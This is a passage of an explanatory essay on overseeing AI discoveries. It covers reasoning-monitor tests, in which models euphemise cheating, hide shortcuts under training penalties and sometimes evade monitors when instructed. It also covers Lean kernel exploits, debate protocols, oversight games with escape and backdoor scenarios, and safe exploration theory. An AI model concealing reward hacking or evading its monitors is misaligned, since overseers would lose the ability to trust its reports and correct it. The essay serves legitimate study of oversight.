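*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang et al., 2025) argues that most practical purposes don't require complete faithfulness, only that a monitor can identify particular things about the model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. Li and colleagues found a case in which a monitor could do this without any internal explanation. The argument seems right for catching a known kind of cheating, but learning from a discovery requires more. A physicist who wants to know why a new detector design works needs the real reasons, because plausible but wrong ones could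 waste months.

The fourth condition is that the monitor catches harmful behaviour. It may fail to do so because it is too weak, colludes with the model it is monitoring, or accepts a biased justification that was not meant to fool it. Davies and Bearman propose publishing the share of harmful acts that get past the monitor. The monitor must also be switched on. OpenAI has said that its monitor would probably have caught its agents' unauthorised activity in a hacking incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, had it been running.

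Finally, the text has to give a monitor information that it can't get from the model's actions. Researchers can measure this by comparing monitors that see only actions, only reasoning, or both. If reading the reasoning stops helping, either the text has become less informative or monitoring of actions has improved. Either way, developers have less reason to keep the text readable. Davies and Bearman found that none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reports all five measurements, although each measurement has been reported by at least one of them.

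### What OpenAI found in GPT-6 Astra

A system card is a document in which a developer reports how it tested a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes unusually detailed tests of monitoring that used evaluations Guan and colleagues designed. Astra carried out a task, and a monitor based on GPT-5.6 Sol answered a question about what Astra had done. OpenAI then compared the answer with the known facts.

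The tests differ in what the monitor has to work out. In an intervention test, researchers change the task, for instance by adding a hint, and the monitor must judge whether the change affected the answer. In a process test, the model solves a problem with few valid solutions, such as a proof that needs a certain theorem, and the monitor must identify which steps the model took. In an outcome test, the monitor must determine a measurable property of the result, such as whether a program passes its tests by cheating.

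The score, called g-mean², is the share of real cases the monitor catches times the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, because it clears no innocent cases. One that catches 90% of the real cases and clears 80% of the innocent ones scores 0.72.

Monitors that read only the reasoning scored lower with Astra than with Sol for most text lengths, as did monitors that saw everything. Monitors that saw only actions scored higher with Astra, but on average they still did much worse than monitors that could read the reasoning.

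Most of the decline came from Astra writing less. Its reasoning was often short or empty and left out evidence that the monitor needed. When OpenAI compared longer texts of matching length, the gap largely closed in three of the test environments but remained in two others. One of these used health questions in which a patient's opinion could sway the model. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning seemed to justify them independently. Astra's final answers were more open about the opinion than its reasoning was, and they acknowledged it more often than Sol's did.

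Wording also affected how easily a monitor could recognise cheating. On programming tasks that no honest solution could pass, Sol tended to describe its workaround as bypassing a constraint, while Astra often described its workaround as ordinary code organisation. OpenAI doesn't take this as proof of deliberate concealment, but even an unintentional euphemism makes cheating look like normal work to the monitor.

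The improvement in monitoring from actions was only partly real. It was real for the health answers, but in another environment both models leaked confidential figures and Astra hid them less skilfully. In two more environments, the difference came mainly from the monitor's mistakes about Sol.

Raschka is less worried about short reasoning. A well-prepared student uses less scrap paper in an exam, and a model that makes fewer mistakes has less backtracking to write down. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than Sol for similar performance, yet few people would call Sol much harder to interpret because it writes less. This is a fair objection to treating brevity as a sign of deceit, but a monitor can't check steps that are missing from the text, whether the model left them out to deceive or because it didn't need to write them.

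An OpenAI test supports the working-memory argument. OpenAI asked models to secretly solve a maths problem while working on a programming task, and chose problems that took Astra 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. Astra could solve them, but a monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions detected the extra work every time. OpenAI concluded that Astra probably can't hide long reasoning inside ordinary text. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra sometimes evaded the company's monitors when testers instructed it to. The danger therefore seems greatest for tasks that need little written reasoning, and the UK institute's maths result suggests that there are now more such tasks.

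### Control over the reasoning text

If a model can change how its reasoning reads without hurting its answers, a monitor has less reason to trust that reasoning. OpenAI measured this ability by pairing questions with instructions about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain words. Long texts are harder to control, so OpenAI compared models at similar lengths. In texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking.

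In one example, Astra was asked which official had been called the "masked man on the white horse" and was told to think about anything else. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly. This fits the working-memory argument, since recalling a name doesn't take a long series of steps. It also shows that readable text may have nothing to do with the answer.

A model's ability to control its reasoning text isn't evidence that it uses that ability to deceive, and OpenAI found that Astra broke safety and security rules less often than Sol. The cause of the increased control is still unclear. It grew during reinforcement learning, along with the ability to do without written reasoning. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning text, and quite confident that changes to the model's design weren't responsible. If the design wasn't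 responsible, keeping ordinary transformers won't be enough to keep their reasoning trustworthy. OpenAI released Astra despite these results, and TNW (2026) reported a public exchange about the model between two researchers who co-wrote the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues.

Comparisons between companies are difficult. Google DeepMind found that, after adjusting for length, its Gemini 4 Argon had no more control over its reasoning than the earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro. This offers little reassurance because Gemini 3.1 Pro already had very strong control, as Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Nobody noticed this when Gemini 3.1 Pro came out because the test didn't exist yet.

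### When the reasoning has no words

With latent reasoning, where a model reasons in vectors instead of text, a monitor would have only the answer, the actions and whatever it could extract from the vectors. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) tested how much this matters by comparing four versions of a small language model with about a billion weights. One answered directly, one wrote out its reasoning, and two reasoned in vectors.

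The researchers added a hint to each question, a sentence in which the user suggested the correct answer. They counted a model as relying on the hint if it gave that answer with the hint but not without it. They didn't use wrong hints because the models rarely reached the same wrong answers on their own, so the monitor could have detected reliance on a hint from the answer alone. The researchers also trained all the models to use hints, since some had ignored them at first and the study needed enough cases.

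On maths problems, written reasoning helped monitors detect when the model relied on a hint, because the reasoning often contradicted the answer. The model's last calculation disagreed with its answer 79% of the time when it relied on the hint, compared with 4% when it didn't. On everyday questions, the model could write plausible support for almost any option. Its reasoning did not include the chosen option in 26% of the cases where it relied on the hint and 7% of the others. Monitors did no better on these questions with the written reasoning than without it.

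To check this explanation, Ferreira and colleagues replaced the reasoning in the hint cases with reasoning from unrelated questions, which created an obvious mismatch. The monitor then ranked a case that relied on the hint above one that didn't 82% of the time, up from 68%. Guessing would give 50%. If many different arguments could make a discovery sound reasonable, it may be closer to the everyday questions than to the sums.

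Probes on the activations at the answer were the best monitors overall, whether the model reasoned in writing or in latent vectors. The researchers also tried to turn the latent vectors into words. On maths problems, translating each vector into the tokens it most resembled often recovered numbers from the calculation, and a monitor trained on these translations did about as well as one that read written reasoning. On everyday questions, the translations were mostly meaningless. One latent model came with a decoder trained to reconstruct each reasoning step, but on these questions the decoder kept producing the same empty phrase about "people".

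The probes were less reliable on a new set of everyday questions. The table shows how often they ranked a pair correctly on data outside their training set.

| How the model reasons | New maths problems | New everyday questions |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning before the answer | 90% | 88% |
| In writing | 91% | 76% |
| In vectors (CODI) | 87% | 74% |
| In vectors, with a decoder (SIM-CoT) | 85% | 53% |

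Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the monitor's access to the network mattered more than whether the model reasoned in writing. Their evidence supports this conclusion for hints in a small model, whose written reasoning in maths was only a line or two of sums. It doesn't show that latent reasoning would be equally safe in a system that makes discoveries, because a person reading text, unlike a probe, can notice a problem that nobody had thought to label.

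### Why a penalty can hide a shortcut

Penalising a model for writing that it is about to cheat can lead it to cheat without saying so. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng quotes, describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that had put direct pressure on the reasoning text. Over the course of training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

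The total number of shortcuts matters as well as the share that go unmentioned. If the run had begun with 100 shortcuts and their number had risen by the same 26% as the signs, it would have ended with 126, and the number unmentioned would have risen from about 11 to about 46. The number mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to about 80, so someone who tracked the language of the reasoning would have thought that the problem was shrinking.

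In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the model's reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning hacking in the other run.

A simple calculation shows why a penalty can have this effect. Suppose a shortcut earns a reward of 1, and an honest attempt earns 0.6 on average because it sometimes fails. The penalty subtracts 0.5 whenever the model mentions a shortcut. A shortcut the model mentions now earns 0.5, less than an honest attempt, but a silent shortcut still earns 1, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns the most. In Google's run, about one in nine of the model's shortcuts was already silent, so training had plenty of silent examples to reward.

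Penalising a model for writing about a shortcut in its reasoning would remove the shortcut only if the model couldn't take it without triggering the penalty. That might be true of a long and complicated scheme, which the model would need to work out in text. Even then, it could learn a euphemism, such as calling the workaround code organisation. Removing the reward for the shortcut itself is more reliable, but somebody has to recognise the shortcut in the finished work. That is hard when nobody has seen the shortcut before, and the first sign of it may well be a sentence in the reasoning.

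Developers can also change how a model writes its reasoning without meaning to. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answers, so training the answers to look good may also affect the reasoning. A penalty on length can remove steps that a monitor needed. Korbak and colleagues warn that even when developers only use a monitor to find and fix flaws in the training tasks, they might, over many training runs, favour models whose reasoning reveals less.

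They don't want developers to rule out all training on the reasoning text. Some of it might teach models to reason more safely, and a large improvement in behaviour could justify a small loss of monitorability. But a developer who accepted that loss would need to measure the behaviour without relying on the text, since the training would have changed what the text reveals.

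## Can a discovery be checked by people who do not understand it?

Overseers can still check a system's results when its reasoning is missing or misleading. Anyone who can multiply can confirm that 8,051 is 83 × 97 without knowing how the factors were found. Mathematics is the clearest case of checking without understanding, because a computer can verify every step of a proof.

### What a proof checker guarantees

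*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that a formal proof spells out each step in terms of the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. There are usually too many steps to check by hand, so mathematicians use software. The most popular choice is Lean. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as both a programming language and a proof assistant. Lean's library, Mathlib, holds a large body of verified mathematics that new proofs can build on.

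In Lean, a proof is a kind of program. For example, a proof that the square of every even number is even is a function that takes a number n and evidence that n is even, in the form of a number k with n = 2k. The function returns the number 2k² as evidence that n² is even, since n² = 4k² = 2 × 2k². A part of Lean called the kernel checks that every piece of the function returns the kind of evidence it should. Confident prose does not affect this check. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Live Science's *Proof by intimidation*, said that requiring AI to write proofs this way would in principle solve most of the problem of convincing but wrong proofs.

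The guarantee depends on the kernel having no exploitable bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open question about repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number N with 3N + 1. Lean accepted it, but it was wrong. The proof exploited a missing check in the kernel, as Lean's creator explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026). It also passed an independently written checker, nanoda, because the week-old version used had a different bug.

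In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson writes that he knows of no case where an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. De Moura replies that fooling both checkers required two unrelated bugs, and that the one in nanoda had already been fixed in the current version. Independent checking still seems worthwhile, but a system that searches for any way to get a proof accepted may find bugs that honest users never would.

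*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean now has four additional kernels. Anthropic's Claude wrote one of them under heavy human supervision, along with a proof that the kernel's method can't lead to a contradiction. The new kernel checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. The official kernel checked the proof, which is slightly circular, and the proof assumes that set theory is consistent. The software that compiles and runs the new kernel could also have bugs, so Lean's developers made a version of the kernel in another programming language to guard against them.

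### Does the statement say what people meant?

Even a perfect kernel shows only that a proof establishes its formal statement. People must still judge whether that statement says what they meant.

Suppose a bank wants a proof that its software never lets a balance fall below zero, and the formal statement represents balances as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 in the natural numbers gives 0. The theorem would then hold for any program, including one that lets customers withdraw money they don't have.

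The mathematician Kevin Buzzard discusses such checks in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post about OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers that October, some with Lean code. He suggests four questions:

- Does the formal statement match the informal one?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove the theorem as stated?
- Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

Software can largely answer the last three questions, but the first needs somebody who understands the subject. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes, Buzzard says that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claimed to prove Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code was only an intermediate result. OpenAI had never said that the code always stated the main theorem, but a reader who saw "comes with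 Lean code" could easily have assumed that it did.

### Proofs that are correct but not understood

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, set by the Clay Mathematics Institute in 2000, asks whether a flow that starts smoothly always stays smooth. In September 2026, an OpenAI system proved that it does not, by showing that a fluid at rest, pushed by a smooth outside force, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time while its total energy stays finite. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked at once, exchanged 2.7 million messages and found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Writing and verifying the proof in Lean took another 17 hours.

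This settled the official problem, which allowed a proof of breakdown to use an outside force. But it left open whether a fluid can break down without one. A formal statement can therefore match the official question and still leave out something people want to know. In November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge announced a solution without the force, which Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes as stronger. Tao called their proof readable but incomplete, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

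OpenAI published a written proof of its result alongside the Lean code. Torres summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen which shows that the written proof and the Lean proof don't correspond. The theorem still holds, but mathematicians who read the written version to learn why it holds are reading an argument that Lean did not check.

Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, also used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. He released about 17 million lines of Lean and no paper. A written version would run to 60,000 pages, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day. They confirmed that it proved the statement already in Mathlib, so they didn't have to rely on a new wording. Several independently written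 checkers also accepted the proof.

On the day that Alpöge announced his proof, another mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of a more general version of the hypothesis. Masullo had written it without AI, and an expert had been reading it for months. Torres reports that within about eight hours, readers using AI models had pointed out problems. Masullo's proof was harder to certify than Alpöge's, even though people could read only Masullo's.

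Many mathematicians want more than certification. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Buzzard as saying of the Riemann hypothesis that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". McBurnett also describes a lecture in which Tao argued that mathematicians should care less about who proves something first and more about "proof digestion", which includes explaining a result and finding the right proof of it. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that a proof must be intelligible and give people insight. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, treats justification and understanding as separate goals, which seems more useful for oversight. A person who only needs to know that a theorem is true can rely on Lean. But they can't learn from the certificate whether the same method would solve a related problem, or what an AI might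 do with it next.

### Debate before a weaker judge

People can use formal verification outside mathematics. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) suggests proving that a set of security policies achieves its purpose under stated assumptions, or that a smart contract (a program that carries out an agreement automatically) can't create a liability above a certain amount. But nobody can write a complete formal definition of a good medical treatment or a fair law.

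For claims like these, researchers have proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that writes a large change to a program. Its opponent says one function returns the wrong value. The dispute narrows to what a piece of library code does, and then to which version of the library the live system uses. The judge can look up the version and decide that point without understanding the rest of the change.

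The same narrowing works for long calculations. Suppose Alice says that a computation of a million steps ends in "yes", and Bob disagrees. Alice writes down what the computer's memory should contain halfway through. If her answer is wrong, at least one half contains an error, and Bob picks a half that does. Alice then writes down the memory contents at the midpoint of that half, and so on. Because 2²⁰ is about a million, only one step is left after 20 rounds, and the judge checks that step.

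Debate can also settle questions that may have no short proof. To show that White can force a win from some chess position, a single witness might have to list a reply to every possible defence. But if two perfect players play out the position, a judge who knows only the rules can see who wins. "AI safety via debate" (2018) generalised this idea by proving that a judge with limited computing time could use a debate to decide any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it directly would take an impractically long time. The proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

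### Arguments too tangled to judge

Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest one can exploit this. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is really the product of two large primes. A quick test can show that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors. Alice divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains it. Bob knows that exactly one of these ten claims is false, but he would have to find the factor to say which, and that could take more computing power than anybody has. This is called an obfuscated argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that such arguments arose naturally in earlier debate experiments.

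Their solution, prover-estimator debate, doesn't require Bob to find the error. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge. If Alice is right about the direction of Bob's error, she gains points in proportion to the size of the error. If she is wrong, she loses points.

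In the example, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that each is equally likely to be false. Each claim then has a 90% chance of being true, while the chance that the number is prime is zero. Suppose, to simplify, that a judge could settle any claim Alice chose. If Alice said that 90% was too low, she would gain 0.1 points nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 points the other time, averaging zero. She could gain on average only by knowing more than Bob about where the error was.

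Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that keeps her gains from dishonesty close to zero on average. He needs somewhat more computing power than she does, and the amount grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each round, so that number has to be small.

An honest Alice needs to know the answer to every subclaim, and her argument must be stable. Let ε be the largest chance that any one subclaim's answer is wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if, however the errors are related,

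P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

Suppose eight of 12 studies find that a drug works. Overturning any two of those eight leaves six, which is not a majority. If the two are chosen at random, each of the eight has a one in four chance of being overturned, but the conclusion changes every time, so ρ is 4. An argument with ten essential steps is less stable. An error in one random step always overturns the conclusion, though each step has only a one in ten chance of being the wrong one, so ρ is 10.

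An honest Alice can guarantee herself an average score of only 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the argument. At a depth of three, that is 1/256 if ρ is 4 and 1/10,000 if ρ is 10. The protocol therefore works best for conclusions that rest on a lot of overlapping evidence, as in much of medicine and law. It is poorly suited to long mathematical proofs, where one wrong sign can invalidate the whole argument, but Lean can check those.

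The protocol risks rejecting sound arguments to avoid accepting bad ones, so some true discoveries would fail. It also depends on people judging the final subclaim correctly. If that subclaim still requires a concept they don't have, dividing the argument does not let them check it. The mathematics was also hard to get right. The original main theorem contained an error in its definition of stability, which three of the co-authors found and fixed in a July 2026 version.

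### When the system is much stronger than its overseer

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how oversight changes as the gap in ability between an overseer and its opponent grows. Language models of different strengths played the overseer (the Guard) and the opponent (the Houdini) in four games. In Debate, the Guard judged an argument between two Houdinis. In Mafia, five Guards tried to identify a secret killer among the players. In Backdoor Code, the Guard looked for a fault hidden in a program. In Wargames, a Houdini playing an advanced AI tried to escape from a fictional company.

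The researchers used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If G is the Guard's rating in a game and H is the Houdini's, then:

P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

A player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about 91% of the time. Models that are better in general aren't always better at a particular game, so the researchers fitted separate lines relating general ability to skill as a Guard and as a Houdini. For a gap of 400 points in general ability, they estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames.

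Debate did best because stronger judges were more accurate, while stronger debaters were no more successful. But a judge who chose between the two sides at random would be right half the time, so 51.7% is barely better than chance. In Backdoor Code, stronger Houdinis won more often because they were more likely to produce a working backdoor, not because they were better at hiding one.

One hope is to cross a large gap in smaller steps, with each trusted model checking a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the next overseer. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose skill in a game rises point for point with general ability and neither role has an advantage. Extra steps then lower the chance of success. By the formula, one step of 400 points succeeds 9% of the time, while two steps of 200 points both succeed only 6% of the time. If the game gives overseers a 400-point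 head start, extra steps help only up to a point, since one step succeeds 50% of the time, two succeed 58% and four succeed 52%.

The experiments used models such as GPT-4o, which are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the percentages do not apply to current models. Engels and colleagues warn that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge. The debate questions had known answers that could be used to detect such deception, but nobody would have a known answer for a real discovery.

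### From a new output to permission to act

In the natural sciences, experiments can provide evidence that doesn't depend on who argues best. *Discovery Foundation Models* (Yang, Yin and Wu, 2026) distinguishes between a novel output, a validated finding and permission to act. A new hypothesis or design is only a candidate until outside evidence supports it, and even a well-supported finding doesn't entitle the system to act on it. A model may be able to design an excellent experiment without being allowed to run it. Its authority can grow from observing and proposing to simulating, and then to carrying out approved actions. Permission applies to a particular action in a particular setting, and people can withdraw it.

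The main example is GALILEO, a system that designs peptides (short chains of amino acids) as possible treatments. One of its peptides, GALILEO-SLC, targets a protein that carries citrate out of mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply most of its energy. At first the peptide was just a novel sequence with a prediction attached. Laboratory tests then showed that it reached the mitochondria. In organoids, small pieces of tissue grown from patients' cells, a concentration of 0.736 micromolar halved measured cell survival, with a sample size of three.

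People can understand the claim that this peptide harms these cells, and measure the harm, without knowing why the peptide's sequence works. The claim that it works by blocking citrate export needs more evidence, because the peptide might be harming the cells in some other way. If the explanation is right, switching off the target protein should have a similar effect, and giving the cells acetate, which can partly replace the missing citrate, should help them survive. The researchers ran both kinds of test, and the results led them towards this explanation. With another peptide, they first suspected general damage to cell membranes, but further experiments led them towards a more specific mechanism.

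An independent replication would go further. Suppose a second laboratory makes its own batch of the peptide and grows organoids from different patients. Before starting, it records its prediction that the halving concentration will be between 0.4 and 1.5 micromolar. The technicians who measure survival don't know which dishes received the peptide. If the result falls within that range, the effect is unlikely to be an accident of GALILEO's robots, samples or analysis. But if both laboratories use the same AI model to analyse their images, both could repeat its mistakes. Yang and colleagues therefore want reports to describe how two tests differed, for example in their data, instruments or methods, instead of just counting the tests.

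A successful replication would validate a claim about cells in a dish. It might justify animal studies, but not giving the peptide to patients, because higher stakes require more evidence.

### What a check can miss

Checking can replace understanding only when people can state the property they want in terms they understand and test for it independently of the system. The diabetes drug metformin largely meets this condition. Millions of people have taken it over more than 70 years. Scientists still don't fully understand how it works, as Carter notes in *The Legibility Problem*, but doctors can check its effect by measuring a patient's blood sugar.

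People have decades of experience with metformin's side effects, but they would have none with those of a newly discovered drug. A drug that lowered blood sugar but damaged the heart could pass a trial that measured only blood sugar. Adding heart tests would catch that problem, but the trial could still miss damage to the liver. Understanding how a drug works helps people guess which organs to examine. Without that understanding, they have to rely on broad tests and past experience.

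Tests can also miss failures in the property they measure. The programs in the Backdoor Code game had to pass their ordinary tests and still give a wrong answer for one chosen input. If one input in a million triggers a fault, 1,000 random tests have about a 0.1% chance of finding it. A formal proof can cover every input, but only for the property it proves. For example, a program proven to sort lists correctly could still send copies of them to a stranger.

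Even a theorem can have effects that its statement doesn't describe. eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026) quotes a post that Tao wrote five days before OpenAI's announcement. Tao warned that an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem could spoil the problem as a source of further advances, especially if a company kept the search private. Lean can't test for this effect on mathematicians, because it checks only whether the theorem's proof is correct.

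People can look for unexpected effects by trying a discovery on a small scale and monitoring more than the intended result. But a drug trial may reveal a new danger only by injuring someone, a risk that doesn't arise when Lean checks a false proof.

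## How far can a learner explore if some mistakes cannot be undone?

AlphaGo could lose any number of practice games before it played Move 37, because every new game started from an empty board. A learner that treats patients or runs a power grid can't start again after a fatal mistake. But reinforcement learning finds new strategies by trying actions and seeing what happens, so overseers have to decide how much a learner may try when some mistakes are permanent.

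Most learning theory does not address mistakes that cannot be undone. It measures a learner by its regret, the gap between its performance and that of a reference policy. Typical theorems show that the average regret per step approaches zero over time, which allows any number of harmful mistakes as long as they become rare. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that such theorems assume no single mistake is too harmful. Theorists often ensure this by assuming that somebody resets the learner after each attempt, or that it can always get back to where it was.

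### Why a low average risk is not enough

If each step carries a 0.1% risk of a disaster that ends the run, the learner has about a 37% chance (0.999^1,000) of surviving 1,000 steps and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000.

A learner can be unsafe even if its average risk approaches zero. Suppose its designers know it will run for T steps and make it more careful when T is larger. The table shows the chance of surviving the whole run for three levels of care.

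| Risk per step | Survival when T = 100 | Survival when T = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/√T | 0.003% | practically zero |
| 1/T | 37% | 37% |
| 1/T^1.5 | 90% | 99% |

The risk per step approaches zero in every row, but long runs are safe only in the last row, where the total risk also approaches zero. A theorem about average regret doesn't show which row describes a given learner.

### An agent that has to try everything

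Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that one natural goal for a learner is incompatible with safety. The goal is to become optimal eventually, whatever the environment turns out to be. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the value of a policy is its expected future reward, scaled so that 1 means the maximum reward forever. Write V for the value of the agent's policy, given everything that has happened so far, and V* for the value of the best policy from the same point. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, with probability 1,

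V* − V → 0

in every environment whose probabilities a computer program can calculate. This sounds lenient, because an agent that has fallen into a trap still qualifies if nothing better is possible from inside the trap.

Under the theorem's "No Heaven" assumption, no course of action in the agent's actual environment has a value that approaches 1. The agent may receive the maximum reward now and then, but it can't reach a point after which it receives that reward almost all the time.

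Suppose an agent controls a valve on a tank that keeps filling up. It opens the valve nine times when the tank is full, and never again. Now imagine an identical environment, except that the tenth opening brings the maximum reward forever. The agent never opens the valve a tenth time, so it can't tell the two environments apart and behaves the same way in both. In the imagined environment, it keeps passing up a value of 1 for something lower. It therefore never becomes optimal there, which contradicts the guarantee of asymptotic optimality. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore open the valve infinitely often. The same argument applies to every course of action that a program can describe, in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring.

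If an agent keeps getting opportunities that each carry at least a probability ε of destroying it, its chance of surviving n of them is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. With ε at 1%, the chance of surviving 1,000 is about 1 in 23,000. The agent can avoid eventual destruction only if such opportunities stop arising. Cohen and colleagues call an agent that no longer gets them "incapacitated", because an agent that can act freely in the real world can normally find some way to destroy itself, such as crashing a car it is able to drive.

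The result depends on how much the guarantee demands. The agent has to do well even in absurd environments, such as one where opening a valve for the tenth time leads to paradise. As a child, one of the co-authors wondered whether he could fly by jumping from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, accepting that he might be missing something wonderful. Cohen and colleagues show that an agent that weighs hypotheses by their probability may likewise stop exploring, and they consider this reasonable. The theorem shows that a learner that knows nothing about its environment in advance can't be sure of finding every worthwhile discovery without also trying whatever would destroy it. It doesn't show that every curious system will be destroyed, or how long destruction would take.

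### Learning from a mentor instead of from disasters

People rarely learn about fatal mistakes by making them. They ask someone who knows. Plaut and colleagues study a learner that can do the same. In each round t it sees an input x, such as a patient's scan, and either chooses an action y or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff μₜ(x, y) is the probability that the action avoids catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened already. Multiplying the payoffs from all T rounds gives the probability of getting through the whole run. If m(x) is the mentor's action, the learner's regret is

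R = μ₁(x₁, m(x₁)) × … × μ_T(x_T, m(x_T)) − μ₁(x₁, y₁) × … × μ_T(x_T, y_T)

If the mentor would have a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe and the learner has a 96% chance, the regret is 0.03. Plaut and colleagues want the total regret, not just the average per round, to approach zero as runs get longer. They also want the share of rounds in which the learner asks for help to approach zero. The learner never observes the payoffs, because in real life people see whether a disaster happened, not how likely it was.

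The learner needs some way to apply the mentor's answers to new inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalisation:

|μₜ(x, m(x)) − μₜ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖

The left side is the change in the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the learner faces x but does what the mentor would do for x′. On the right, ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two inputs, and L is a constant. If the inputs are similar, the mentor's action for x′ may be wrong for x, but it changes that chance only slightly.

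Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, give the example of spots on X-rays. A spot of 3 millimetres and one of 3.1 probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 millimetres, the assumption could hold only if the description of the inputs placed those two spots far apart.

### Why a few questions may not be enough

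Local generalisation alone doesn't make the learner safe. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the learner asks the mentor in a shrinking share of rounds, its worst-case regret approaches 1 as the run gets longer. In that worst case, the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

Their proof divides the possible inputs into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky. Which action is safe varies at random, so the learner can't use an answer about one section to infer anything about the next. The risky action is safe at the section's boundaries and most dangerous in the middle, where its risk is L divided by twice the number of sections.

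Suppose there are 1,000,000 rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, and L is 1. The learner asks no questions in at least nine-tenths of the sections, so it has to guess there and gets about 450,000 actions wrong. A wrong action has, on average, a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The expected number of catastrophes is therefore 11.25, and the chance of avoiding them all is about 1 in 77,000. These odds would be no better if the learner knew every input in advance.

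In this construction, the mentor's behaviour follows no pattern a learner could pick up. Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by assuming the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs for which the class includes every possible combination of actions. For example, a class might contain all policies that order a biopsy for every spot above some size and wait otherwise. Its VC dimension is 1, because no such policy orders a biopsy for the smaller of two spots and waits on the larger. In the impossibility proof, the VC dimension equals the number of sections, which grows without limit.

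If the class has finite VC dimension and the inputs aren't too concentrated on a few values, both the regret and the rate of asking can approach zero. This also holds when an adversary chooses the inputs, if the class has finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter condition.

### When the learner asks

The algorithm gives a weight to each policy that the mentor might be following. It queries the mentor at random times and lowers the weights of policies that would have answered differently. For each new input, it picks a policy at random according to the weights. Before taking the action that policy proposes, it finds the nearest stored case in which the mentor took the same action. If that case is too far from the new input, it queries the mentor, follows the answer and stores the new case.

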